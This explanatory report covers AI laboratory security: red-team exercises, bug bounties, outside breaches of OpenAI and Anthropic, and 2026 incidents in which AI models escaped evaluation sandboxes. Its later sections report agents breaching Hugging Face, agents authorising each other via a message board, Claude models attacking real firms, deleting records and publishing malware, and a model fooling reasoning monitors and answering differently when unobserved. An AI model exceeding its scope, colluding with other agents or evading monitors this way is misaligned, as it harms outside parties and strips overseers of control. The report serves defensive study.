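The rules should also include the name of the person who authorised the test, and that person must have the power to do so. Testers need a signed letter and a phone number that someone will answer, even at midnight, in case a guard stops them. Buying a company's software does not entitle a laboratory to authorise an attack on that company's systems, so the laboratory has to ask the supplier for permission or leave those systems out.

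If the defenders know the date of the exercise, they will watch more closely than usual, and the laboratory will overestimate how well they normally perform. But if nobody near them knows, investigators might interview an innocent colleague whose account the testers are using, or a lawyer might call the FBI. A control group of perhaps four people who know about the exercise can prevent this if one of them hears about every serious investigation before it goes further. The testers should also use the account of a volunteer or an invented employee.

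Everyone in the control group should be able to stop the exercise with one phone call and no explanation. Good reasons to stop include a disrupted training run, exposed customer data, and signs that a real intruder is in the same system. The organisers should test the phone number beforehand, preferably at night.

### A fictional exercise

At a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 staff, the board's security committee wants to know whether an account with a recruiter's permissions can reach the store where researchers keep unpublished training methods. Four internal testers get ten working days to find out. They may use any internal tool the account can open, but they may not touch training runs, customer data or suppliers' systems, or threaten or bribe anyone.

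Four people besides the committee and the testers know about the exercise: the head of security, a company lawyer, the personnel officer who created the fictional recruiter, and a senior engineer who doesn't run the store. Any of the four can call a stop, and the testers must then halt within ten minutes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The testers begin |
| Tuesday, 11:10 | A training run slows down, and the engineer calls a stop |
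| Tuesday, 12:00 | The engineer finds that faulty hardware caused the slowdown, and the testers resume |
| Wednesday, 14:20 | The testers enter a restricted area that a recruiter should not be able to open |
| Wednesday, 14:26 | The monitoring software raises an alert |
| Thursday, 10:50 | An analyst reads the alert, assumes the recruiter has joined a new project and closes it |
| Thursday, 16:30 | The testers read the planted file |
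| Friday, 09:15 | The software raises a second alert |
| Friday, 09:40 | Another analyst recognises an intrusion |
| Friday, 10:05 | The security lead on duty cuts off the account |

The answer to the committee's question is yes, but the times are more useful. The software reacted within six minutes, but a report to the board that gave only that figure would be very misleading. No person looked at the alert for more than 20 hours. When an analyst did, the laboratory still had 5 hours and 40 minutes to stop the testers from reaching the file. After reading it, the testers kept their access for another 17 hours and 35 minutes, long enough for a real thief to copy a great deal.

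Both sides meet on the following Monday and go through the week hour by hour. The testers describe what they did, and the defenders add what they saw and when. The analyst who closed the first alert explains that the alert didn't show the area was restricted. The analyst probably wouldn't volunteer this if managers used the meeting to assign blame. The two sides also compare their records, because suspicious activity that none of the testers recognises may be the work of a real intruder.

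The meeting produces three findings, and each gets an owner and a deadline. The head of research infrastructure has one week to remove a permission left over from a finished project. The head of detection has three weeks to make alerts identify the affected asset. The last finding is that nobody is required to read this kind of alert on the day it arrives. Fixing this requires more analysts, so the head of security, who controls the budget, has eight weeks to do it.

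Nine weeks later, two testers who weren't involved the first time try to reach the same store. The old permission is gone, and in five days they find no other way in. On Tuesday afternoon an analyst reads an alert within 25 minutes and sees at once which store it concerns. But on Saturday an alert waits 11 hours because the laboratory has filled only half of the new posts. The first two findings are closed and the third stays open. If the second team had checked only the old permission, the laboratory would have believed that all three were fixed.

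### Choosing who does the testing

The fictional laboratory used its own staff, which is one of four arrangements. In the table, "secrecy" covers both surprise and keeping the findings confidential.

| Arrangement | Independence | Knowledge of the systems | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent internal team | Low, especially if testers and defenders have the same boss | High, and it grows every year | Salaries all year round | Findings stay inside, but colleagues may recognise the testers' habits |
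| Contracted firm | Moderate, since the firm usually wants another contract | Low at first | High for each exercise, nothing in between | Good, although another organisation now knows the weaknesses |
| Bug bounty | High, since the laboratory doesn't choose who takes part, but it does set the scope and the prices | Usually low | Low for each finding, plus staff time spent on poor reports | Weak, since the laboratory has little control over strangers |
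| Government or non-profit tester | High, if the laboratory can't edit the conclusions | Low at first, though an intelligence agency may know a lot about the attackers | Possibly free, apart from staff time | Depends on the agreement and on who else receives the results |

An internal team can run small exercises every month and remember last year's mistakes. After years of working alongside the defenders, it can also come to share their assumptions, including the wrong ones. An outside firm won't share those assumptions but may spend much of its contract learning how the systems work. Giving the firm documents and an ordinary account at the start makes sense, since a real attacker may have had a year to learn the same things.

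RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommends that laboratories use third-party red teams that realistically simulate the attackers that worry them. This is a demanding standard, because the industrial spies RAND considers at its third security level might have ten professionals working for several months. If "several" means four, that is about 170 person-weeks, while four testers working for two weeks supply eight. A laboratory that holds off the smaller team has some reason to think it could stop an opportunistic hacker, but much less reason to think it could stop organised criminals and almost none to think it could stop a determined state.

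OpenAI has disclosed two partnerships with outside firms. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that SpecterOps, a firm that specialises in simulated attacks, would continuously test the company's corporate, cloud and production systems. The announcement omitted details that OpenAI could have shared safely, such as how many exercises SpecterOps would run each year and who would receive its reports. It also gave no results, though one would not expect it to describe weaknesses that OpenAI had yet to fix.

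The second partner is Cathedral Systems, a start-up that uses AI agents for attack and defence. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI said it was planning an "internal security sprint" in which Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences alongside the company's own teams. According to a Reuters article carried by NDTV, the announcement came after Reuters had asked OpenAI about employees' complaints over security, though the timing doesn't prove that the questions caused it. Close cooperation between the teams would help them find and fix weaknesses quickly, but it would be a poor way to test whether defenders would notice a surprise attack. The exercise was still in preparation, so it had not yet produced any evidence about OpenAI's defences.

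Government and non-profit testers may be less worried about losing a customer. RBC-Ukraine reports that two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found several weaknesses. Such testers look for a way through the safeguards, whereas the audits that laws may require check whether the company does what it is supposed to do.

### What a bug bounty buys

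OpenAI's security bounty began in April 2023 and had paid rewards for 409 weaknesses by late March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A few days later, DIGIT reported 417 rewarded weaknesses and an average reward of about $591 over the latest three months. At that average, all 417 rewards would total about $246,000. This estimate is rough because older rewards may have been higher or lower, but it is well below $347,000, the lowest pay OpenAI advertised for one offensive security engineer.

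The comparison makes the bounty look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the staff who read the reports. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, from the programme's first year, quotes the founder of Bugcrowd calling the early response "noisy". Many participants were beginners who hadn't yet learned to find serious problems. AI tools have since made it much easier to write a convincing report about a weakness that doesn't exist. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them produced with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

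OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards on the day it announced the sprint with Cathedral. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical weakness in a core product can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional findings can still earn a basic $100,000, which bonuses can raise to about $172,000. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical weaknesses rose more than fourfold on average. Clubic describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with a single click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

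Part of the new money goes to people who make the defenders' work easier. A researcher who supplies a reliable demonstration of the problem can earn an extra 15%, and regular contributors receive larger bonuses. This seems a sensible response to the large number of bad reports, although Clubic points out that OpenAI doesn't present it as one. Higher rewards will probably attract more beginners as well as more skilled researchers, so whether the rewards work depends partly on whether OpenAI has enough staff to read all the reports.

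A bounty is a poor substitute for the exercise described above. Most participants start outside the company, and the rules generally tell them to stop when they find something sensitive. They can show that an outsider could get in, but they aren't supposed to explore the systems to see how long the defenders take to react. The events of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic showed what can happen when researchers continue some way beyond initial access.

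### Hacktron and OpenAI

In July 2026, Hacktron researchers got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, starting from a weakness in OpenAI's community forum, which runs on another company's software. Plumb (2026) writes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that they got from there to OpenAI's main internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They then proposed one harmless change as proof and stopped.

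Hacktron and OpenAI give slightly different accounts of what Hacktron reached. Hacktron's researchers say they did not study or download OpenAI's source code, though they could have read it and might also have been able to reach employees' Slack messages and email. OpenAI told *The Wall Street Journal* that its review found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata (information about files) in private repositories, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*. Both accounts may be true, since proposing even a small change involves reading something. In its statement, OpenAI did not mention its defenders noticing anything beforehand.

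It is less clear whether OpenAI had authorised all this. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes the researchers as working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which invites the public to test its systems. The company reportedly fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. But under the programme's rules, at least in a copy from November 2025, testers may use only their own accounts unless OpenAI permits more, and none of these reports mentions extra permission. Entering employees' accounts therefore seems to have gone beyond the rules, even though the researchers stopped early and reported what they had found.

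OpenAI chose to treat them as helpful. In an early version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised not to take legal action over "accidental, good faith violations" of the rules, and the payment suggests a similar attitude here. Hacktron now says on its media page that OpenAI has partnered with it to find weaknesses. A company is probably wise not to punish people who bring it bad news, but the uncertainty is still a problem, because a researcher who reads about this case can't tell whether doing the same thing next year will lead to a reward or a legal threat.

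The payment also shows that a bounty can badly underprice a finding. The researchers had reached a repository that holds valuable information about OpenAI's algorithms, according to people who spoke to the *Journal*. They received about a quarter of a month's pay at the bottom of the range OpenAI advertised for an offensive security engineer. OpenAI promised to top up rewards from the 30 days before its November increase, but Hacktron's payment came too early to qualify, as the press had reported it by 18 September.

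### Cathedral and Anthropic

Before OpenAI announced its work with Cathedral, the start-up had broken into some of Anthropic's systems. Cathedral was founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Its human researchers spent several days looking for a way in through Anthropic's own software. They then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and Cathedral's AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October 2026.

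Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, information about salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights, customers' messages or the models' answers. The two accounts are compatible but give very different impressions. Losing salary records or business contacts may be embarrassing, but a discussion of an unreleased model could contain the kind of compact idea that RAND thinks is hard to protect.

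Inc. Russia, relaying *The Washington Post*, gives the fullest summary of the dispute. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal in the industry. That doesn't answer the accusation about disclosure, because a tester can read very little data and still leave actions out of the report. Settling the matter would require comparing Cathedral's report with Anthropic's logs.

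UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the work "authorized testing". It began that way, since Anthropic's bounty programme invited outsiders to look for weaknesses, but it is disputed whether everything Cathedral did stayed within that invitation. Anthropic could authorise testing only of systems it controls, which excludes the software suppliers' systems. Cathedral told the suppliers about the weaknesses, but this did not give it permission to test their systems.

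Both companies also have a stake in how the story is told. Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies, so a dramatic finding helps its business. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and would rather not alarm investors. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers and that the company could have done better.

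Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It then shut down the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. This is encouraging, but "some" could mean most of the activity or very little of it. A planned exercise would have recorded when Cathedral first entered, when the first alert appeared and when a person acted on it. Without those times, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic caught the intruders within minutes or after they had read what they wanted.

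### How red teams fail

Both sets of researchers got in through software from other companies. An exercise limited to OpenAI's or Anthropic's own code would have missed these weaknesses, and the result might have looked reassuring. The people who run a system often write the scope of its tests, and they tend to leave out what they don't own, what they plan to replace soon, and what they already suspect is weak. They may do this in good faith, because paying testers to confirm a known problem can seem wasteful.

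Internal tools are also often omitted. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews.

The remedy is to let someone outside the tested team choose the objective and scope. A board committee could start by including everything that might lead to the protected asset, and require a written reason and an expiry date for each exclusion. Contracts with important suppliers could permit an annual test. If a supplier refuses, the laboratory can at least give the testers an account on its own systems with access similar to that of the supplier's software, to test what an attacker could do after getting into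 that software.

A second problem arises when everyone agrees that an exercise's findings are alarming, but the laboratory assigns them to "infrastructure" or "research" instead of a person. If each quarterly exercise produces 12 findings and the laboratory repairs eight, 16 known weaknesses remain after a year, and any intruder who finds the reports can use them as a guide. Each finding needs one named owner with the authority and money to repair it, a deadline, and a retest by someone else. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* claims that the company's new process gives every finding a verified owner and independently retests each repair after deployment.

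Some findings will be too expensive to repair. For each of these, an executive should sign a statement that accepts the risk and expires after perhaps six months. Executives may become more willing to pay for a repair when the alternative is signing such a statement. If the list of unrepaired weaknesses keeps growing, the laboratory should delay the next exercise and lend the testers to the engineers to help with repairs, since finding more weaknesses does little good while known ones are waiting to be fixed.

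Testers can also succeed too easily. If the same careless habit lets them in every time, they have little reason to try anything harder, and the board learns nothing about the defences further inside. One answer is to start the next exercise with the access they gained last time, and require them to reach something new or stay unnoticed for longer. Somebody still has to fix the original weakness, because real attackers could use it too.

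It also helps to judge the testers by what the laboratory learned rather than by how often they got in. An exercise in which the defenders caught the testers within an hour can be very informative. But a string of failed attempts to get in offers only limited reassurance. If an attacker would succeed one time in four, ten independent exercises would all fail about 6% of the time. Real exercises by the same team are far from independent, so their repeated failure is weaker evidence of security than that figure suggests.

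The last failure is the hardest to see in a report. A firm that depends on one laboratory for much of its income may soften its conclusions, agree to a narrow scope or avoid embarrassing an executive. In OpenAI's announcement of the November sprint, Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised the company for "setting an important example" before the work had begun. Such praise is common in business announcements, and Cathedral had shown with Anthropic that it was willing to embarrass a large laboratory, though Anthropic was not paying it a consultant's fee at the time. Internal testers may face even more pressure, because the managers they criticise may help decide their promotions.

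A laboratory can reduce this pressure by paying a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result, and by changing firms every few years, even if the new firm needs time to learn the systems. A board committee, instead of the head of security, can hire the firm and decide whether to renew its contract. The testers should also send their full report to that committee and to management at the same time, so that nobody can ask them to rewrite the worst findings before the committee sees them.

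## Containing models during risky tests and answering alerts

Human red-team testers can stop when somebody phones them. Laboratories also run tests in which an AI model does the attacking, and security staff have to keep the model from acting outside the test.

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Laboratories use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs. The test would reveal little if safeguards blocked the model's attempts, so researchers reduce the safeguards and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from outside systems. According to Anthropic, these evaluations also favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and researchers run them many thousands of times. With one error in the isolation, a capable model that has been told to hack something can reach real companies'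 systems.

### How OpenAI missed the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 incident arose mainly from ExploitGym, an evaluation that OpenAI ran in its own sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but AI agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

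OpenAI's technical report shows that the company's staff had several chances to stop the tests earlier, even if it is hard to blame anyone for an unknown flaw.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules | The information didn't lead to an effective response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
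| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over an internal software service | They took the service offline and made repairs; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a breach | It asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
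| 20 July | Credentials from OpenAI's investigation matched ones in Hugging Face's | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |

The team in May and the responders in June had both seen signs of agents exchanging messages. Yet OpenAI says the people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance. They sensibly repaired the damaged service, but the evaluations restarted two days later.

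On 27 June the monitoring software raised an alert and responders traced it to the right evaluation, but the run continued. A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests the earlier rules left too much to the judgment of whoever was on duty.

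OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but didn't run them on these evaluations either. Reuters found that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations at once.

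The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert came eleven days later, on 19 July. But the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

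Stopping the models completely took longer still. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found and shut down another version. To stop a model quickly, a laboratory needs a current list of where every copy is running, so somebody should be responsible for keeping that list.

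### Anthropic's incidents and the months before anyone noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records there. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real.

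The same outside partner had built all of these evaluations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only defence. It says it needed a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed, so apparently nobody was checking this reliably before each run.

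Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but usually it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic counts four incidents involving seven runs. If a laboratory reviewed a random 5% of its runs, it would have only about a 30% chance of including at least one of those seven. Live monitoring would have left more time to intervene, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

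Critics in Congress complained that the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic then found the fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and the break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic says that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and that the AI agents it used to search for the relevant transcripts missed some. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, though Anthropic was using its own model to look for its models' misconduct. Under its agreement, METR can access transcripts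 from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it.

Anthropic has also changed its view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. The company still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but security teams have much less reason to count on a model to notice an open connection and stop.

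### Anthropic's rules for the next test

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them under new practices, which it says it also follows internally. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards are exempt.

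The company doesn't assign the steps to particular jobs, so the last column below is an inference from the security roles that laboratories advertise.

| Step | What Anthropic asks for | Suggested owner (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation by default | A hardened sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the service that runs the model | Infrastructure security engineer |
| Verification before every run | A check of the configuration, after supervised attempts by the model to find weaknesses in the sandbox | Offensive security engineer who didn't build the sandbox |
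| A solvable task | Confirmation that the challenge has a solution in principle | Evaluation designer, with a second researcher checking |
| Explicit scope | Instructions that name the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries | Lead researcher for the evaluation |
| Real-time monitoring | Continuous checks of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against that scope | Detection and response engineer |
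| A stop and a human alert | An automatic end to any run that breaks the scope, with a warning to a person | On-call security responder |

Someone other than the builder should do the verification, because a builder who has misunderstood a setting will probably misunderstand it again when checking. Anthropic recommends doing the supervised attempts without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, since the test could otherwise cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The configuration check can be quick. For example, a program could try to reach an outside address that the laboratory controls, and keep the evaluation from starting if it gets an answer.

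Checking that a task has a solution matters for security as well as research. Before the July incident, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever correctly solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. The agents that went looking elsewhere seem to have been the ones that couldn't finish their tasks. A laboratory can't drop every task that its models fail, because it needs hard ones to measure the next model. But it can have the designer prove that a solution exists, and it can give the model an easy way to give up. The January incident at Anthropic shows why a way to give up is useful, as the model attacked outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

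The scope corresponds to the rules of engagement for a human red team. In the four incidents, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now recommends writing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If that claim is false and the model discovers this, it may start to doubt whether anything else in the test is real.

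Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence of a real target was unambiguous. Clear instructions probably help with some models, but a laboratory still needs the sandbox.

Isolation by default also doesn't cover tests that need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its evaluations, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. If they can't, the cautious choice is to drop the test, though the laboratory may then know less about the model it releases.

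Partners may commit to these rules and still not follow them, and Anthropic's post doesn't mention inspections or penalties. Before enabling the model for each evaluation, a laboratory could require the partner to send proof of the configuration check. If the model runs on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory can also cut it off without relying on the partner, even when the sandbox belongs to someone else. The contract should make clear that the on-call responder can do this without asking the partner first.

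### What the analyst does after software has sorted the alerts

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of software that monitor its models before the human response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

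The analyst therefore receives a case that already includes an explanation, which saves time but may be misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An analyst who read only the monitors' summary might have made the same mistake. It is safer to start with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, such as records of whether network traffic left the sandbox.

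Analysts also have to decide whether to stop the run before they fully understand what happened. Under OpenAI's August rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop.

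OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a concern, so a model could still act for an hour under the rule if both periods ran to their limit. The company is working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page. Anthropic's new classifier for its internal tests is faster because it blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a human. But every false alarm interrupts a test, so researchers have an incentive to ask for a less sensitive setting.

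Security staff also have to check alerts that software or other people have dismissed. Suppose the software discards 10,000 alerts a week, and an analyst rereads 300 of them at random and finds nothing wrong. At the usual 95% confidence level, the share of real problems among the discarded alerts could still be as high as 1%, or 100 missed cases a week. Anthropic found that some of its human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed flagged training environments as false alarms, which let flawed ones stay in use.

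The researcher who owns an evaluation shouldn't decide alone when to restart it after a stop, since they want the result. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that frontier reinforcement learning runs (which train a model by rewarding success) should not continue without structured safety documentation.

### OpenAI's response times, live and replayed

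OpenAI has published two sets of figures for its expanded monitoring, according to Business Today. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This was much faster than the eleven days in July.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through the new system. It raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If someone had acted on such an alert in July, the attack would probably not have reached another company.

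A replay is weaker evidence than a live test, partly because the company already knows what it is looking for. OpenAI says that during its investigation it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. If the replayed system included those improvements, it was tested on behaviour it had already been adjusted to catch. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the new monitoring, whereas live agents might change their behaviour when blocked.

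The replay didn't test the staff either. In June OpenAI's responders received a real alert and let the run continue, so an early alert on a recording doesn't prove that anyone would have stopped the run. It also doesn't show how many false alarms they would have had to handle that day. The September incident is better evidence on both points because real people had to respond, though it is a single case that OpenAI chose to describe. An unannounced exercise, like those that imitate human intruders, would test the software and the staff together.

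On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. For research workloads, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time before the order, so in a case like September's, which took up to 18 minutes to reach a reviewer, detection would still account for most of the delay.

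### Treating AI agents as insiders

One proposal is to manage AI agents with the rules a laboratory already uses for insiders. Each agent would have its own identity, temporary least-privilege access, and a named employee responsible for it. The July incident supports at least part of this idea. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for an internal service, which would make it harder to tell from access records which agent had done what.

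Comparing agents to employees is less helpful for vetting. An agent has no employment history or criminal record to check, but a laboratory can run the same model through a difficult situation thousands of times, which no employer can do with a job applicant. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models were willing to in roughly 30%. These figures may not carry over to real systems, and Anthropic's earlier testing had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

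Deterrence also works less well on AI agents than on employees. Linwei Ding risked his career and prison, but a company can't fine an agent or have it arrested. The agents in these incidents were trying to finish the work the laboratory had given them, and they didn't need a grievance, a debt or an approach from a foreign service to motivate them.

Requiring two approvers is also much less useful if both are agents. Two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake, whereas two employees may have different loyalties and notice different things. During the July incident, one OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated that as permission. For dangerous actions, at least one approver should be a person, and agents should be unable to approve each other's requests.

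Interviews with a model can also be unreliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 answered questions about possible harm inconsistently, and that it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Human suspects may behave similarly, but investigators can rerun an agent from any point in the record, change one piece of evidence and see whether it acts differently, so they have less need to rely on its explanation.

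A laboratory can also act on much weaker suspicion with an agent than with an employee. Suspending an employee over a single odd log entry could damage an innocent person's career. Pausing an agent usually wastes some computing time and delays a researcher, so it makes sense to stop the agent at the first unexplained connection and investigate afterwards.

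## Moving engineers and researchers into urgent security work

Emergency reassignment means temporarily moving staff from their normal work to urgent security or safety work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on other departments for many of the engineers needed to build sandboxes, monitors and access rules. Reassignment gives a laboratory more people within days, whereas hiring takes months, and the reassigned staff already know the systems. But it interrupts their normal work, and many of them have never done security work before.

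### Anthropic's effort of April 2026

In early April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Where necessary, this effort took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic says it began the effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using autonomous agents on a large scale, and new infrastructure was appearing too quickly for a security effort of fixed size to keep up.

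Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company doesn't say what the criteria were, who judged whether teams had met them, or what happened to the teams that hadn't met them by then.

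Besides cutting standing access, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations. Most of this work needs doing only once on each of many systems, so it suits a temporary workforce. For example, before blocking a service's outgoing traffic, someone must find out which connections the service needs, and the product engineer who built it may know this better than a security specialist.

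Some press coverage made the effort look like a response to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. At the end of August, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described the reassignment as something the company was doing at the time, and didn't mention that it had started in April. The mistake is easy to make because most of Anthropic's post is about changes it made after the incidents.

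The April effort began as a precaution, when nobody at Anthropic knew that a Claude model had broken into outside systems during a test in January. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. This was a serious gap, because the 150 additional engineers could not help with a problem outside the scope of their work.

Anthropic took another emergency measure in April. For about a month it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules it uses to train models, because it had been producing them faster than it could check them. The environments' owners tested and repaired them while other staff rebuilt the review process. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and required a new certification for each repaired one before using it in another training run. In this case the company published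 the condition for returning to normal, at least in outline.

### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI describes a "code red" that mobilised more than 250 people from its security, research and product departments. They worked across more than 100 service areas, and management told them the effort came before everything except critical business operations. OpenAI doesn't give the dates.

The connection to another reported move is less clear. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carries the Reuters investigation of November 2026, cites one unnamed source for the claim that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August. The source said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive overseeing product development, ordered the move. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same share on the record in September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with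 OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The share is therefore well supported, but the month still depends on Reuters' source.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* is probably describing the code red when it says that OpenAI assigned 25% of its "product" engineers to an earlier sprint. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to reproduce weaknesses and prepare repairs, which closely matches OpenAI's description of the code red. If all 250 people in the code red had been production engineers, OpenAI would employ about 1,000 production engineers. Since some came from security and research, either that total would be lower or the 25% would include people who weren't in the code red.

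Accounts also differ on how much time people gave. Brockman's description sounds like a full-time assignment, but TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to "set aside some time". Headcount alone is a poor measure of the effort, because 250 people each giving one day a week would do only as much work as 50 full-time engineers.

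### From inventory to verified fix

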